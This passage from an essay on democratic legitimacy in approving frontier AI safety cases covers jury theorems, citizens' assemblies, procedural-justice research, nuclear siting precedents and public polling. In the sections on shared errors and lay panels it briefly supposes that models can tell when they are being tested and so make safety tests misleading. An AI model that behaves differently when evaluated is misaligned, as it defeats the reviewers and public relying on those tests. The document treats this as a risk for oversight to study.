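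This answers Rudner's argument better than Betz does. Rudner showed that somebody has to decide how bad each error would be, but that person doesn't have to be the scientist. If the public supplies *L* and *B*, or simply the 99%, an expert can apply a value judgment without making it.

Experts would still have some discretion. Their confidence is a matter of judgment, and forecasters' records on catastrophes are too limited to show whose estimates are reliable. A lenient reviewer could report 99% confidence where a strict one reports 95%, just as jurors differ about which doubts are reasonable. Regulators also can't anticipate every choice that experts will have to make. For example, few people writing rules for AI in 2023 would have thought to specify how testers should count refusals.

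Martino Lena's proposal would help with the choices that nobody foresaw. The European Union's AI Office would keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers have to make value judgments. Developers would record what they decided at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide. Outsiders could then see, for example, that one company counts refusals as successes and another ignores them. Disclosure alone would leave these decisions to the companies, so the proposal is most useful for finding out which choices need a public rule next.

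All this requires more than a single public vote on one number. The British government's guidance *Managing risks to the public* recommends involving the public alongside the technical analysis, which seems right, since many of the choices come up only once the analysis has begun. Experts and the public can share responsibility for a decision even if the decision doesn't divide neatly into facts and values. The experts would use discretion as a judge does, under rules that other people made and can change.

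### Whose values do the experts have?

As long as experts have discretion, their values matter. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the most influential approach to studying human extinction depends on values that few people share. The approach combines transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something beyond human, with total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being, and strong longtermism, which often puts the distant future first. The best-known definition of existential catastrophe covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Most people would probably find it strange to group these together.

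The evidence suggests that these values are rare, but it is indirect. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey covered the people who now review frontier models, and many of them may reject all three doctrines. Cremer and Kemp themselves call for much more research on what the public thinks.

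But unusual values could make a huge difference to a safety case. In the earlier example of a year's delay that costs a million lives, a reviewer who counts only people alive now should accept the case once they are about 99.99% confident that the model won't kill everyone. One who also counts future people should demand 99.99999999%. Longtermist values could also make a reviewer too lenient. Someone who thinks humanity must reach advanced technology could see a permanent halt as a catastrophe in itself, and so accept weaker evidence. A bystander who knows only that the reviewers have unusual values can't tell whether they will be too strict or too lenient.

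Critics reply that the majority has often been wrong about morality. A few centuries ago, most people in many societies accepted slavery and the subjection of women, and the small minorities who objected were right. Climate scientists don't represent the public either, and hardly anyone wants to replace them with people chosen at random. Cremer and Kemp partly agree. They say a view can be unrepresentative without being wrong, and they want public deliberation to guide experts, not replace them.

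The reply is a good reason not to treat an opinion poll as a test of moral truth, but it doesn't justify a minority applying its values to everyone else without telling them. John Stuart Mill argued for women's equality in print, where anyone could answer him, and had to persuade others before the law changed. A reviewer who quietly demands far more or far less evidence than the public asked for gives nobody that chance. If the public has set the bar at 99% and the reviewer thinks it should be 99.99999999%, they should report honestly whether the case reaches 99%, and then campaign for a higher bar.

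## Can people without technical training judge a safety case?

Even if a reviewer honestly reports whether a safety case reaches 99%, everyone else has to take that report on trust. Bystanders would need less trust if people like them could check the reviewer's work. A citizens' assembly could do this. It is a group chosen by lot to reflect a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and gives a recommendation or decision. Suppose 101 people chosen this way have to decide whether the developer's argument in the invented release is sound. Few of them know anything about AI, but they might still judge it well, according to an old mathematical argument.

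### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out his assumptions. The group chooses between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Each voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one of them is right doesn't make it more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

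For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*, so each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right. If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time, which would be more often than a lone specialist who is right 90% of the time.

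Under the same formula, larger groups do worse when each voter is slightly less accurate than a coin flip. If each voter is right with probability 0.45, the majority is right about 37% of the time in a group of 11 and only about 16% of the time in a group of 101.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer independent of the vote. Whether the developer's argument is sound is such a question, but whether the residual risk is tolerable may not be. The theorem is therefore at most a reason to trust the assembly's judgment of whether the argument is sound.

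### When everyone reads the same tests

A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in Condorcet's sense, because people who never speak to one another may still have read the same report or learned the same methods, and these can mislead all of them at once. Everyone in the assembly would depend on the developer's tests, as would a panel of specialists.

Suppose the tests are accurate for 80% of safety cases and misleading for the other 20%, perhaps because some models can tell when they are being tested. Each citizen judges correctly 70% of the time when the tests are accurate and 30% of the time when they mislead. One citizen would then be right 62% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 80%. Specialists might be right 90% of the time with accurate tests and 10% with misleading ones, so a majority of 11 would already reach about 80%. Adding more people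 to either group would then achieve almost nothing. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann have proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem with this kind of ceiling, in which the circumstances that members share limit the reliability of even a very large group.

Specialists can raise the ceiling if some of them notice that the tests are misleading, as the fourth reviewer may have done. Adding more votes does not make up for missing that problem.

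Shared errors do even more damage when they all favor the same verdict. Suppose people tend to trust developers, so that each citizen correctly accepts 80% of sound cases but correctly rejects only 40% of unsound ones. If half the cases are sound, each citizen is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 such citizens would accept nearly all the sound cases but also about 98% of the unsound ones, so it would be right only about 51% of the time. Applying Condorcet's formula to the 60% average would wrongly put the majority's accuracy at 98%. Specialists who all believe that careful developers should keep building could fail in the same way.

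Adding members who know less can also make a group's judgment worse. If three specialists are each independently right 90% of the time, their majority vote is right about 97% of the time. If 98 citizens who are each right 55% of the time join them with equal votes, the majority is right only about 89% of the time. An assembly would therefore do better to question the specialists than to outvote them.

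Estlund does not rest his defense of democracy on the theorem. He points out that political choices often involve more than two options, and a reliable vote between the last two helps little if someone has already discarded the best one. In the invented release, voters might never be offered the option of a trial in a few hospitals. He also doubts that we can assume voters do better than chance. Someone with a bad system of beliefs, such as racism, can easily do worse than chance on every question those beliefs affect.

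If voters are only slightly better than chance, their majority is reliable only when the group is very large. Estlund calls it "almost certain" that a majority of 1,000 people will be right if each has a 51% chance, but Condorcet's formula gives only about 73%. It takes about 10,000 such people to reach 98%.

Estlund can give up the theorem because his theory needs only modest accuracy. The earlier example of a board that was right 60% of the time showed that a safety board needs more than modest accuracy.

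### Landemore's argument from diversity

The political scientist Hélène Landemore thinks ordinary people can do better than modestly well, and that it doesn't take thousands of them. In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, Landemore (2012) argues that a group's success at solving problems depends less on how able its members are than on its "cognitive diversity", meaning differences in how they see a problem, sort it into categories, look for solutions and predict what will happen. Cognitive diversity is not the same as diversity of gender, race or opinion, though they probably often go together.

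In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Landemore (2013) gives an example in which three members of the French parliament choose a city for a pilot program. The first proposes Marseille, which is worth 7 out of 10. The second suggests Paris (8). The third objects that Paris is expensive and offers Grenoble (9), which reminds the first of Caen (10). All three knew about Caen, but none would have proposed it at the start. Three people who thought alike might have stopped at Marseille. Landemore concludes that a country should choose representatives by lot rather than by election, because a lottery would produce a more varied group.

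The argument relies on work by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their computer simulation, 2,000 points are arranged in a ring, each with a value, and programs called agents search for the highest one. Each agent is a list of three different numbers between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4, 13. This agent checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with 4 and 13, and repeats the list until no jump helps. When an agent in a team gets stuck, another can carry on from the same point. Hong and Page found that ten agents chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better as a team than the ten that did best alone. They thought the best agents were too similar and got stuck in the same places. They also published a theorem, which Page named "Diversity Trumps Ability".

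In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson replies that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page assume that any agent working alone will sometimes fail, that all the agents working together will always succeed, and that several copies of one agent do no better than a single copy. It follows almost immediately that the whole collection beats copies of the best agent. If there are six kinds of agent, 50 picked at random from 10,000 will almost certainly include all six kinds, while the best 50 will probably be copies of the same agent. This has little bearing on hiring, because job applicants aren't copies of one another. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to Landemore's use of the theorem.

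Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputes the explanation. If diversity caused the random team's success, the most diverse possible teams should do even better, but they did worse than the typical random team. This is a strong objection to Hong and Page's measure of diversity, but perhaps a weaker one to their idea that diversity helps a team. The measure compares lists position by position, so it treats 10, 6, 17 and 17, 10, 6 as completely different even though they contain the same three jumps. Both were among Thompson's ten best agents, which fits Hong and Page's suspicion that the best agents are often alike.

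The bigger problem for safety cases is that the model, as Landemore acknowledges, assumes an "oracle", an easy way to tell how good a proposed answer is. The French politicians had one, since each of them recognized a better city as soon as somebody named it. The reviewers of the hypothetical release have no oracle. The fourth reviewer has pointed out the problem with the tests, but the other three still don't agree that it is a problem.

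Research on groups also suggests caution. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, ability tends to matter more than diversity when people solve hard technical or mathematical problems, though the reverse tends to be true when they estimate a quantity. *The more the merrier?* adds that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose right answer is hard to demonstrate. Judging whether a safety case is sound seems to be such a problem.

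But everyone can recognise some gaps in a safety case once someone raises them. If a nurse in the assembly asks whether anyone tested the model on questions from frightened patients, the developer can look it up, and everybody will see whether the test is missing. Landemore's argument is much more convincing for finding omissions like this than for reaching a verdict. Her argument is also, as she says, a priori, and she accepts that majority rule amplifies any prejudice that most voters share, so we need evidence of what actual groups have done.

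### Why should everyone else defer?

Suppose the assembly does its work well and votes 65 to 36 to accept the safety case. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that other citizens would still have no good reason to defer blindly to the assembly.

The lottery was supposed to produce a group that thinks like the public, but after several days of evidence the group no longer does, as the organizers intended. A bystander who stayed at home can't say "people like me have decided", because she doesn't know whether the same evidence would have put her among the 65 or the 36. She could defer to the members because they are now better informed, but the three reviewers who favor release are better informed still. If the reviewers' knowledge doesn't give them authority over her, it is hard to see why the assembly's knowledge should.

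*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests telling the rest of the public the assembly's reasons, through the media and supporters of its conclusions. If the assembly was a representative sample, the arguments that persuaded it should persuade many others. This is sensible, but it means conceding much of Lafont's point, because the bystander would then be weighing the reasons for herself. Sharing the reasons is also harder for a safety case than for most policies, because the decisive evidence may be confidential.

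Lafont's objection only counts against treating the majority's verdict as if everyone had reached it. Assemblies can still be useful, because the 36 could publish their doubts and a legislature could ask the developer to answer them.

### What groups have done with AI

Companies have consulted the public about AI since at least 2023, mostly without giving up any power. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) rank such exercises by how much power the organizer hands over. At level 0, the company or government decides alone. At level 1, it hears the public's advice. At level 2, it follows that advice unless it uses a veto, and at level 3, it has no veto. At level 4, it must hold a binding process whenever a stated condition is met, and at level 5, the public's own institutions decide when and how to hold one.

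In early exercises, AI companies gave the public little control over their models. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles to train a model it released. In Meta's Community Forum on chatbots, people who used chatbots and people who didn't began with different views on questions such as whether a chatbot may be offensive. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that the two groups' views generally grew closer as they deliberated.

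The table shows three exercises from late 2025. The first two were Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of the public answers a survey, studies and discusses the subject, and then answers again.

| Exercise | Who took part | Information | Opinions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American poll on AI rules, October | 202 people nationally and 52 from Colorado | Briefing materials on Colorado's AI law | Compared with control groups of 273 and 67 | Advice to policymakers |
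| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, November | 503 people in the United States and India | Briefings vetted by outsiders, and sessions with experts | More open to risky uses if given safeguards | Advice to six companies |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November | 40 people from the French-speaking regions | Talks by experts and two members of parliament, with questions | More favorable to AI on average, by their own account | 20 proposals that bind nobody |

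The American poll, which the lab describes in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, has the best design for measuring changes of opinion. Its control group can show how many people would have changed their minds without deliberating, for example because of the news. But the poll was about algorithms that help decide who gets a job or an apartment, not about frontier models.

The industry forum came closer to frontier AI because it discussed agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if, for instance, the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar summary and calls the forum a possible blueprint. Neither names a decision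 that any of the six companies changed because of the forum.

The Swiss assembly shows how hard it is to recruit a random group. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organizers invited 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177, about 1 in 40 of those invited, volunteered to give up two weekends. The volunteers were more educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the political right. The weighted lottery that selected the final 40 corrected some of this imbalance, but weighting by age or education can't remove the bias towards people who want to spend four days on AI.

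The assembly's members heard from experts, chose five issues and wrote their own proposals. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but the professor who gave the opening talk and spoke again on the second day belonged to the AI center that organized the assembly. The center's report mentions no comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether members became more favorable to AI because they understood it better or because of who taught them.

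None of these groups judged an actual safety case, and the Swiss members didn't ask to. They proposed a federal AI office and an independent audit body, so they wanted someone other than the companies to check AI, but not necessarily themselves. Others have supported a more direct role for citizens. In 2017, South Korea's government resumed building two nuclear reactors after a citizens' panel recommended it, and Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a citizens' assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance.

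### One evening at Harvard

Whoever chooses an assembly's witnesses may strongly influence its answer. A small study of a public event offers some evidence of this, though it wasn't designed to test the idea.

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience then questioned Soares for another 13 minutes.

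In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

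The study can't show what the public thinks, or how a group chosen by lot would respond, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's median answer was already 50% before the talk, whereas AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin did raise counterarguments, but the only guest speaker was an advocate for one side who also co-wrote the study. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. No second audience heard an optimist instead, so we don't know whether these people would have moved just as far in the other direction.

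The newcomers' answers are the most relevant to an assembly. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and their average confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares interpret the growing confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But an eloquent speaker who was wrong could also make newcomers more confident. Since nobody knows the true probability, the study can't show whether the newcomers learned something or were merely persuaded.

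### What a lay panel could do

Groups without technical training have weighed trade-offs about AI, as the industry forum did when it considered which safeguards would make riskier uses acceptable. They have also questioned expert witnesses and raised concerns that a safety case would probably leave out, such as the Swiss members' worry that people will become dependent on AI and see less of one another. We know much less about how well they do these things.

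These exercises didn't test whether such a group can tell a sound safety case from an unsound one, notice misleading tests, or resist a persuasive witness who is wrong. Researchers could test this with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could give old safety cases, some with known faults, like the Nimrod's, and others with none, to panels of citizens, panels of specialists, and panels of citizens with a specialist adviser. They should count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, because a panel that accepts every case can still have a good average score.

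In the meantime, the assembly in the invented release could still ask each of the three favorable reviewers whether they had any evidence apart from the developer's own tests. If all three say no, their agreement counts for less, and the members need patience but no technical training to find that out. But the developer could then send a specialist to explain, confidently and in detail, why this model can't recognize a test. The fourth reviewer would say the explanation is wrong, and the members would have to decide whom to believe.

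## When do people accept an approval they did not choose?

Suppose the assembly believes the developer's specialist and recommends the release, and a regulator then approves it. Nearly all of the 10 million people at risk had no part in either step. If most of them go along with the approval, it has perceived legitimacy, but their acceptance doesn't prove it was rightful.

How people react to an approval matters in practice, since a regulator that nobody believes will struggle to get anything built or released. A common argument for public participation is that people accept decisions more readily when someone has listened to them. Researchers have tested this claim for decades, and it seems to be only partly true.

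### A say that comes too late

In 1990, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, an experiment with 179 undergraduates. An experimenter set each student a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the goal, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

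People seem to value being heard even when it gets them nothing. This is a problem for anyone who judges a procedure by how satisfied people are with it, because a developer could hold a hearing after signing its safety case and still improve its ratings. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) cites a warning from Robert MacCoun that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

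Calling a procedure fair is different from accepting its result, though, and by 2009 few researchers had measured acceptance. That year, Esaiasson's team surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the actual procedure, and only three of those looked specifically at whether people accepted the decision.

### Getting the result you wanted

The team then ran 27 experiments of its own in Sweden, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, usually on whether to ban religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, researchers gave each school class money, about $290 on average, to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers asked people what result they wanted, varied how the decision was made, and then asked how willing people were to accept it. A 28th experiment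 tested the findings on 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel.

The table shows five of these experiments. The lowest possible willingness to accept the decision counts as 0 and the highest as 1.

| Difference in procedure | Participants | Effect of the procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A referendum instead of expert officials | 312 adults | 0.10 | 0.40 |
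| Experts who let the class speak first, instead of experts who don't | 118 students | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero | 0.18 |
| A fair vote, instead of one the experimenter made the class repeat | 210 students | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Representatives chosen by lottery or by election | 289 students | Indistinguishable from zero | 0.39 |
| A referendum instead of local politicians | 1,001 adults | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero | 0.42 |

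Getting the preferred result detectably affected acceptance in all 27 main experiments, while the procedure did in only seven. In those seven, the result mattered roughly two to six times as much as the procedure. A referendum is probably the most persuasive procedure a government can offer, yet in the first row, someone who lost a referendum would be about 0.30 less willing to accept the decision than someone who got the result they wanted from officials.

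The first experiment also shows why earlier research made procedures seem to matter more. Holding a referendum raised people's rating of the procedure's fairness by 0.285, and a rating one point higher went with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.108, and a small effect in the other direction brings the total down to 0.097. Researchers who measured only the link between ratings and acceptance would conclude that fairness matters a great deal, which is true of *perceived* fairness. But governments can change only the procedure, and the referendum raised perceived fairness by much less than a point, so its effect on acceptance was much smaller.

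People also see a procedure as fairer when it gives them the result they wanted. In the national sample, getting the preferred result raised people's rating of the procedure by 0.258, about twice the effect of holding a referendum (0.123). If bystanders called the approval of the hypothetical release unfair, or investors called it fair, we would therefore have to find out whether they were judging the procedure or the result.

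In separate work, Esaiasson compared ways for politicians to respond to the public. Listening to people and explaining a decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did, provided people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the decision were hard to convince of that.

Fair procedures still matter despite these findings. In *An integrative framework*, a review of the research, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report that a fair outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with a particular decision, while a fair procedure matters more for their opinion of the institution that made it. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust over the long term. A safety board that rules on dozens of cases has more reason to care about these longer-term effects than a company asking for one approval.

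### When the decision is about danger

The Swedish results concern a ban on religious symbols, which doesn't threaten anyone's life, so they may not carry over to people who fear for theirs. The few studies of technological and environmental risk had mixed results. In a 2010 study of underground carbon dioxide storage, Bart Terwel and colleagues found that people trusted decision-makers more when those decision-makers had listened to interest groups. In 2008, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist reported survey experiments on environmental risk in Switzerland and the United States, in which procedures made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them. Esaiasson and colleagues note that Earle and Siegrist's study measured support for the decision-makers' efforts in general, and varied only whether experts gave the public a voice.

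If Earle and Siegrist are right, fair procedure will increase acceptance least among the people with the most at stake. But the Swedish experiments tested only procedures that a normal democracy might use. None of them compared a public body with a company that profits from the answer, the comparison that matters most for frontier AI. The only blatantly unfair procedure was the repeated vote in the classroom experiments, in which the experimenter sided with the losing option and made the class vote again. It had the largest effect of any procedure in those experiments. People may care much more about whether a procedure is rigged than about which of two decent procedures is used.

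### Five nuclear decisions

Nuclear power provides examples of real decisions about danger that can be studied with decades of hindsight. The cases below come from Britain, the United States, Finland, Sweden and South Korea, and the public had far more say in some than in others.

| Decision | Who judged safety | Who could refuse | What they decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B reactor, Britain | The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate | The inspectorate and the energy secretary | Approval in 1987 | The reactor started supplying power in 1995 |
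| Yucca Mountain waste repository, United States | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission, and Nevada unless Congress overrode it | Congress overrode Nevada in 2002 | The federal government abandoned the project in 2010 |
| Eurajoki waste repository, Finland | The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority | The municipality, the government and parliament | Approval in principle in 2001 | The government licensed construction in 2015 |
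| Forsmark waste repository, Sweden | The Radiation Safety Authority and an environmental court | The municipality and the government | Approval in 2022 | Construction began in 2025 |
| Shin-Gori 5 and 6 reactors, South Korea | The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission | The government, which promised to follow a citizens' panel | Resumption in 2017 | Construction continued |

#### Sizewell B

The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board wanted to build a pressurized water reactor, Britain's first, on the Suffolk coast. A public inquiry under the lawyer Frank Layfield sat for 340 days between January 1983 and March 1985. Objectors could present evidence and cross-examine the board's witnesses, which bystanders to an AI release can't do. But the government refused to pay the objectors' costs, so volunteers and small groups had to argue against the board's engineers and lawyers.

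Layfield recommended approval, and the energy secretary, Peter Walker, gave it in March 1987. The Chernobyl disaster had happened after the hearings ended, but the inquiry did not reopen. The objectors lost, but they did affect later decisions, because Layfield's recommendation led HSE to publish its levels of tolerable risk.

The inquiry led to the reactor's approval, but we can't tell how many people it persuaded, because a protester who gave up after 340 days may have accepted the decision or may just have been tired.

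#### Yucca Mountain, Eurajoki and Forsmark

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and few people would choose to live above it. In 1982, the United States Congress told the Department of Energy to compare several possible sites for a repository. Five years later, before the studies were complete, Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

The law gave Nevada's governor a veto that a majority in both houses of Congress could override. Kenny Guinn used the veto in April 2002, and Congress overrode it by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Congress, and the Obama administration dropped the project in 2010. The project was not revived even after staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished their safety review and found that the design met nearly all the requirements. The main exceptions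 concerned rights to land and water.

Finland and Sweden gave municipalities the veto. In Finland, the waste company Posiva investigated four municipalities, and the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept the repository in January 2000. Parliament approved it the next year by 159 votes to 3.

The Swedish company SKB dropped two municipalities as possible sites for a spent nuclear fuel repository after residents voted against it in local referendums, in Storuman in 1995 and in Malå in 1997. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Swedish law allows the national government to override a municipality in exceptional circumstances, but the government did not need to, because Östhammar's council voted in favor by 38 to 7 in 2020.

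Swedish experts had disagreed about the repository's safety much as the reviewers in the invented release do. In January 2018, the Radiation Safety Authority advised the government to approve the repository. On the same day, the environmental court said that SKB had not shown that its copper canisters would resist corrosion for long enough. The council and the government approved the repository when this dispute was publicly known, so the local vote didn't depend on hiding the doubts, though it couldn't settle whether the canisters will last.

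#### Shin-Gori 5 and 6

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop work on two reactors that were more than a quarter built. His government suspended the work rather than cancelling the reactors, and set up an independent committee to run a public deliberation. The government promised in advance to follow the result.

The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose a panel of 500 from them to reflect the population. The panelists studied briefing materials for a month, and 471 completed a final three-day meeting in October. In the first survey, 36.6% of respondents had favored resuming construction, 27.6% had favored stopping, and the rest were undecided. At the end, 59.5% of the panel voted to resume and 40.5% to stop. A majority of the panel (53.2%) also supported reducing the country's use of nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted to keep it at the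 same level.

The government resumed construction within days. About 93% of the panel had said they would respect the result even if it went against their own opinion. This high figure does not necessarily contradict the Swedish experiments, because the panel's members had spent a month on the question and answered as members of the panel. Someone who only read about the result in a newspaper is in a different position, as Lafont's objection to citizens' assemblies would suggest. The panel also reflected the whole country, so people living near the reactors had only a few of its seats.

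The panel's two recommendations also had different outcomes. Construction continued, but the panel's view was binding only while the government in office supported it, and Moon's successor, elected in 2022, abandoned the policy of phasing out nuclear power.

### Was the real choice already made?

People who lose after a consultation often complain that it was staged. This complaint is hard to test, because an honest consultation and a staged one can both end in approval. Useful evidence includes what the organizers committed to beforehand and whether they have ever complied when someone told them no.

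The complaint applies most strongly to Yucca Mountain. Congress named the site by law in 1987, so the later hearings couldn't choose another, and when Nevada objected, Congress overruled it. The complaint has some force for Sizewell too. In December 1979, more than three years before the inquiry opened, the British government announced that it expected to order about one new nuclear station a year for a decade. Layfield examined Sizewell B's safety and cost at great length, and he could still have advised against it. But he would have been opposing national policy, and the minister who made the final decision belonged to the government that had set that policy. Britain built only one of the planned reactors, mainly because the economics looked bad once the government privatized the electricity industry.

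In Sweden, Storuman and Malå said no and SKB left, which is good evidence that later municipalities could have done the same. A weaker version of the complaint still applies to Östhammar, because SKB had spent 11 years preparing the site by the time the council voted, and refusing must have become harder every year.

South Korea's deliberation is the hardest to dismiss as staged, because the panel voted against President Moon's campaign promise and he accepted the result. Some critics suspected that Moon wanted a graceful way out of the promise, but even if he did, he couldn't control how the 471 panelists voted. The stronger criticism is that the panel could only resume or cancel two partly built reactors. The money already spent favored finishing them, and a panel asked before construction began might have voted differently.

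Bystanders could ask the same questions about the hypothetical release. If the developer has already signed contracts with customers, a hearing will probably change little. If it has held ten consultations without changing a decision, people have reason to stop attending. The industry forum on AI agents would not do well on these questions. Lind and colleagues' experiment suggests that participants may feel better even when a hearing changes nothing, so their satisfaction is poor evidence that anyone listened.

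### What else could explain the difference?

The two countries that honored a local veto are the two whose repositories went ahead. But five decisions are too few to show that a veto produces acceptance, and the places differ in other ways.

Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations. Residents knew people who worked there, and the municipalities depended on the industry for jobs and, in Eurajoki's case, a lot of tax revenue. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and after decades of nuclear weapons tests there, many residents no longer believed federal officials who told them something was safe. Finns and Swedes also trust their public institutions more than Americans do, so they might have accepted a repository without a veto, and Nevadans might have rejected one even if Congress had asked for their consent.

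Money complicates the comparison further. In 2009, SKB and its owners agreed to provide up to 2 billion kronor of benefits to the two Swedish municipalities still competing for the repository, with three-quarters going to the one that lost, which helped avoid the appearance of a bribe. Compensation can backfire without such care. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) surveyed 305 Swiss residents near a possible repository site. About 51% said they would accept a repository, but only about 25% said so once the researchers mentioned a payment. The money in Sweden may have helped, had no effect or made the decision harder, and we can't tell which from the vote in Östhammar.

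The waste companies also looked for places that would agree. SKB could approach one municipality after another until it found a willing host, because a repository endangers mainly the people near it. If a frontier model could kill people in any country, one town's consent would not cover everyone at risk. The closest equivalent would be to release the model only where people accept it, but that would not protect everyone else from a pandemic that began there. The Nordic reliance on volunteers therefore probably does not carry over to frontier AI. The veto may, since a public body that can say no is more believable than one that can only comment.

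### Who do Americans want to decide?

Recent American polls consistently show that few people want each AI company to decide for itself. Gallup asked in 2025 who should make the rules for AI safety and let respondents pick more than one answer. 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and only 16% chose each company on its own. On a different question, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

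Other pollsters asked about the government's role. The Annenberg Public Policy Center polled 1,330 people in February and March 2026. AIPI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, polled likely voters in June. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey from August.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 1,330 people | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 65%, about right 26%, too much 8% |
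| Annenberg, same survey | 1,330 people | Should the federal government or state governments take the lead? | Federal government 52% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should government review of advanced AI be required or voluntary? | Required, by nearly three to one |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | American adults | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |

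The wording may have influenced some of these answers. Before one of its questions about testing by government experts, AIPI told respondents that the tests would check whether AI could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Reading that list probably makes people more likely to support testing. But a majority also supported more regulation when Annenberg asked a plainer question, including 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats, so loaded wording can't explain the whole result.

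Americans agree much less about which public body should decide. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to AI development, but there was little agreement on who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Annenberg found that a narrow majority favored federal leadership, but a collection of polls by Public Citizen (2026), which also campaigns for regulation, includes a finding that voters trust the states more.

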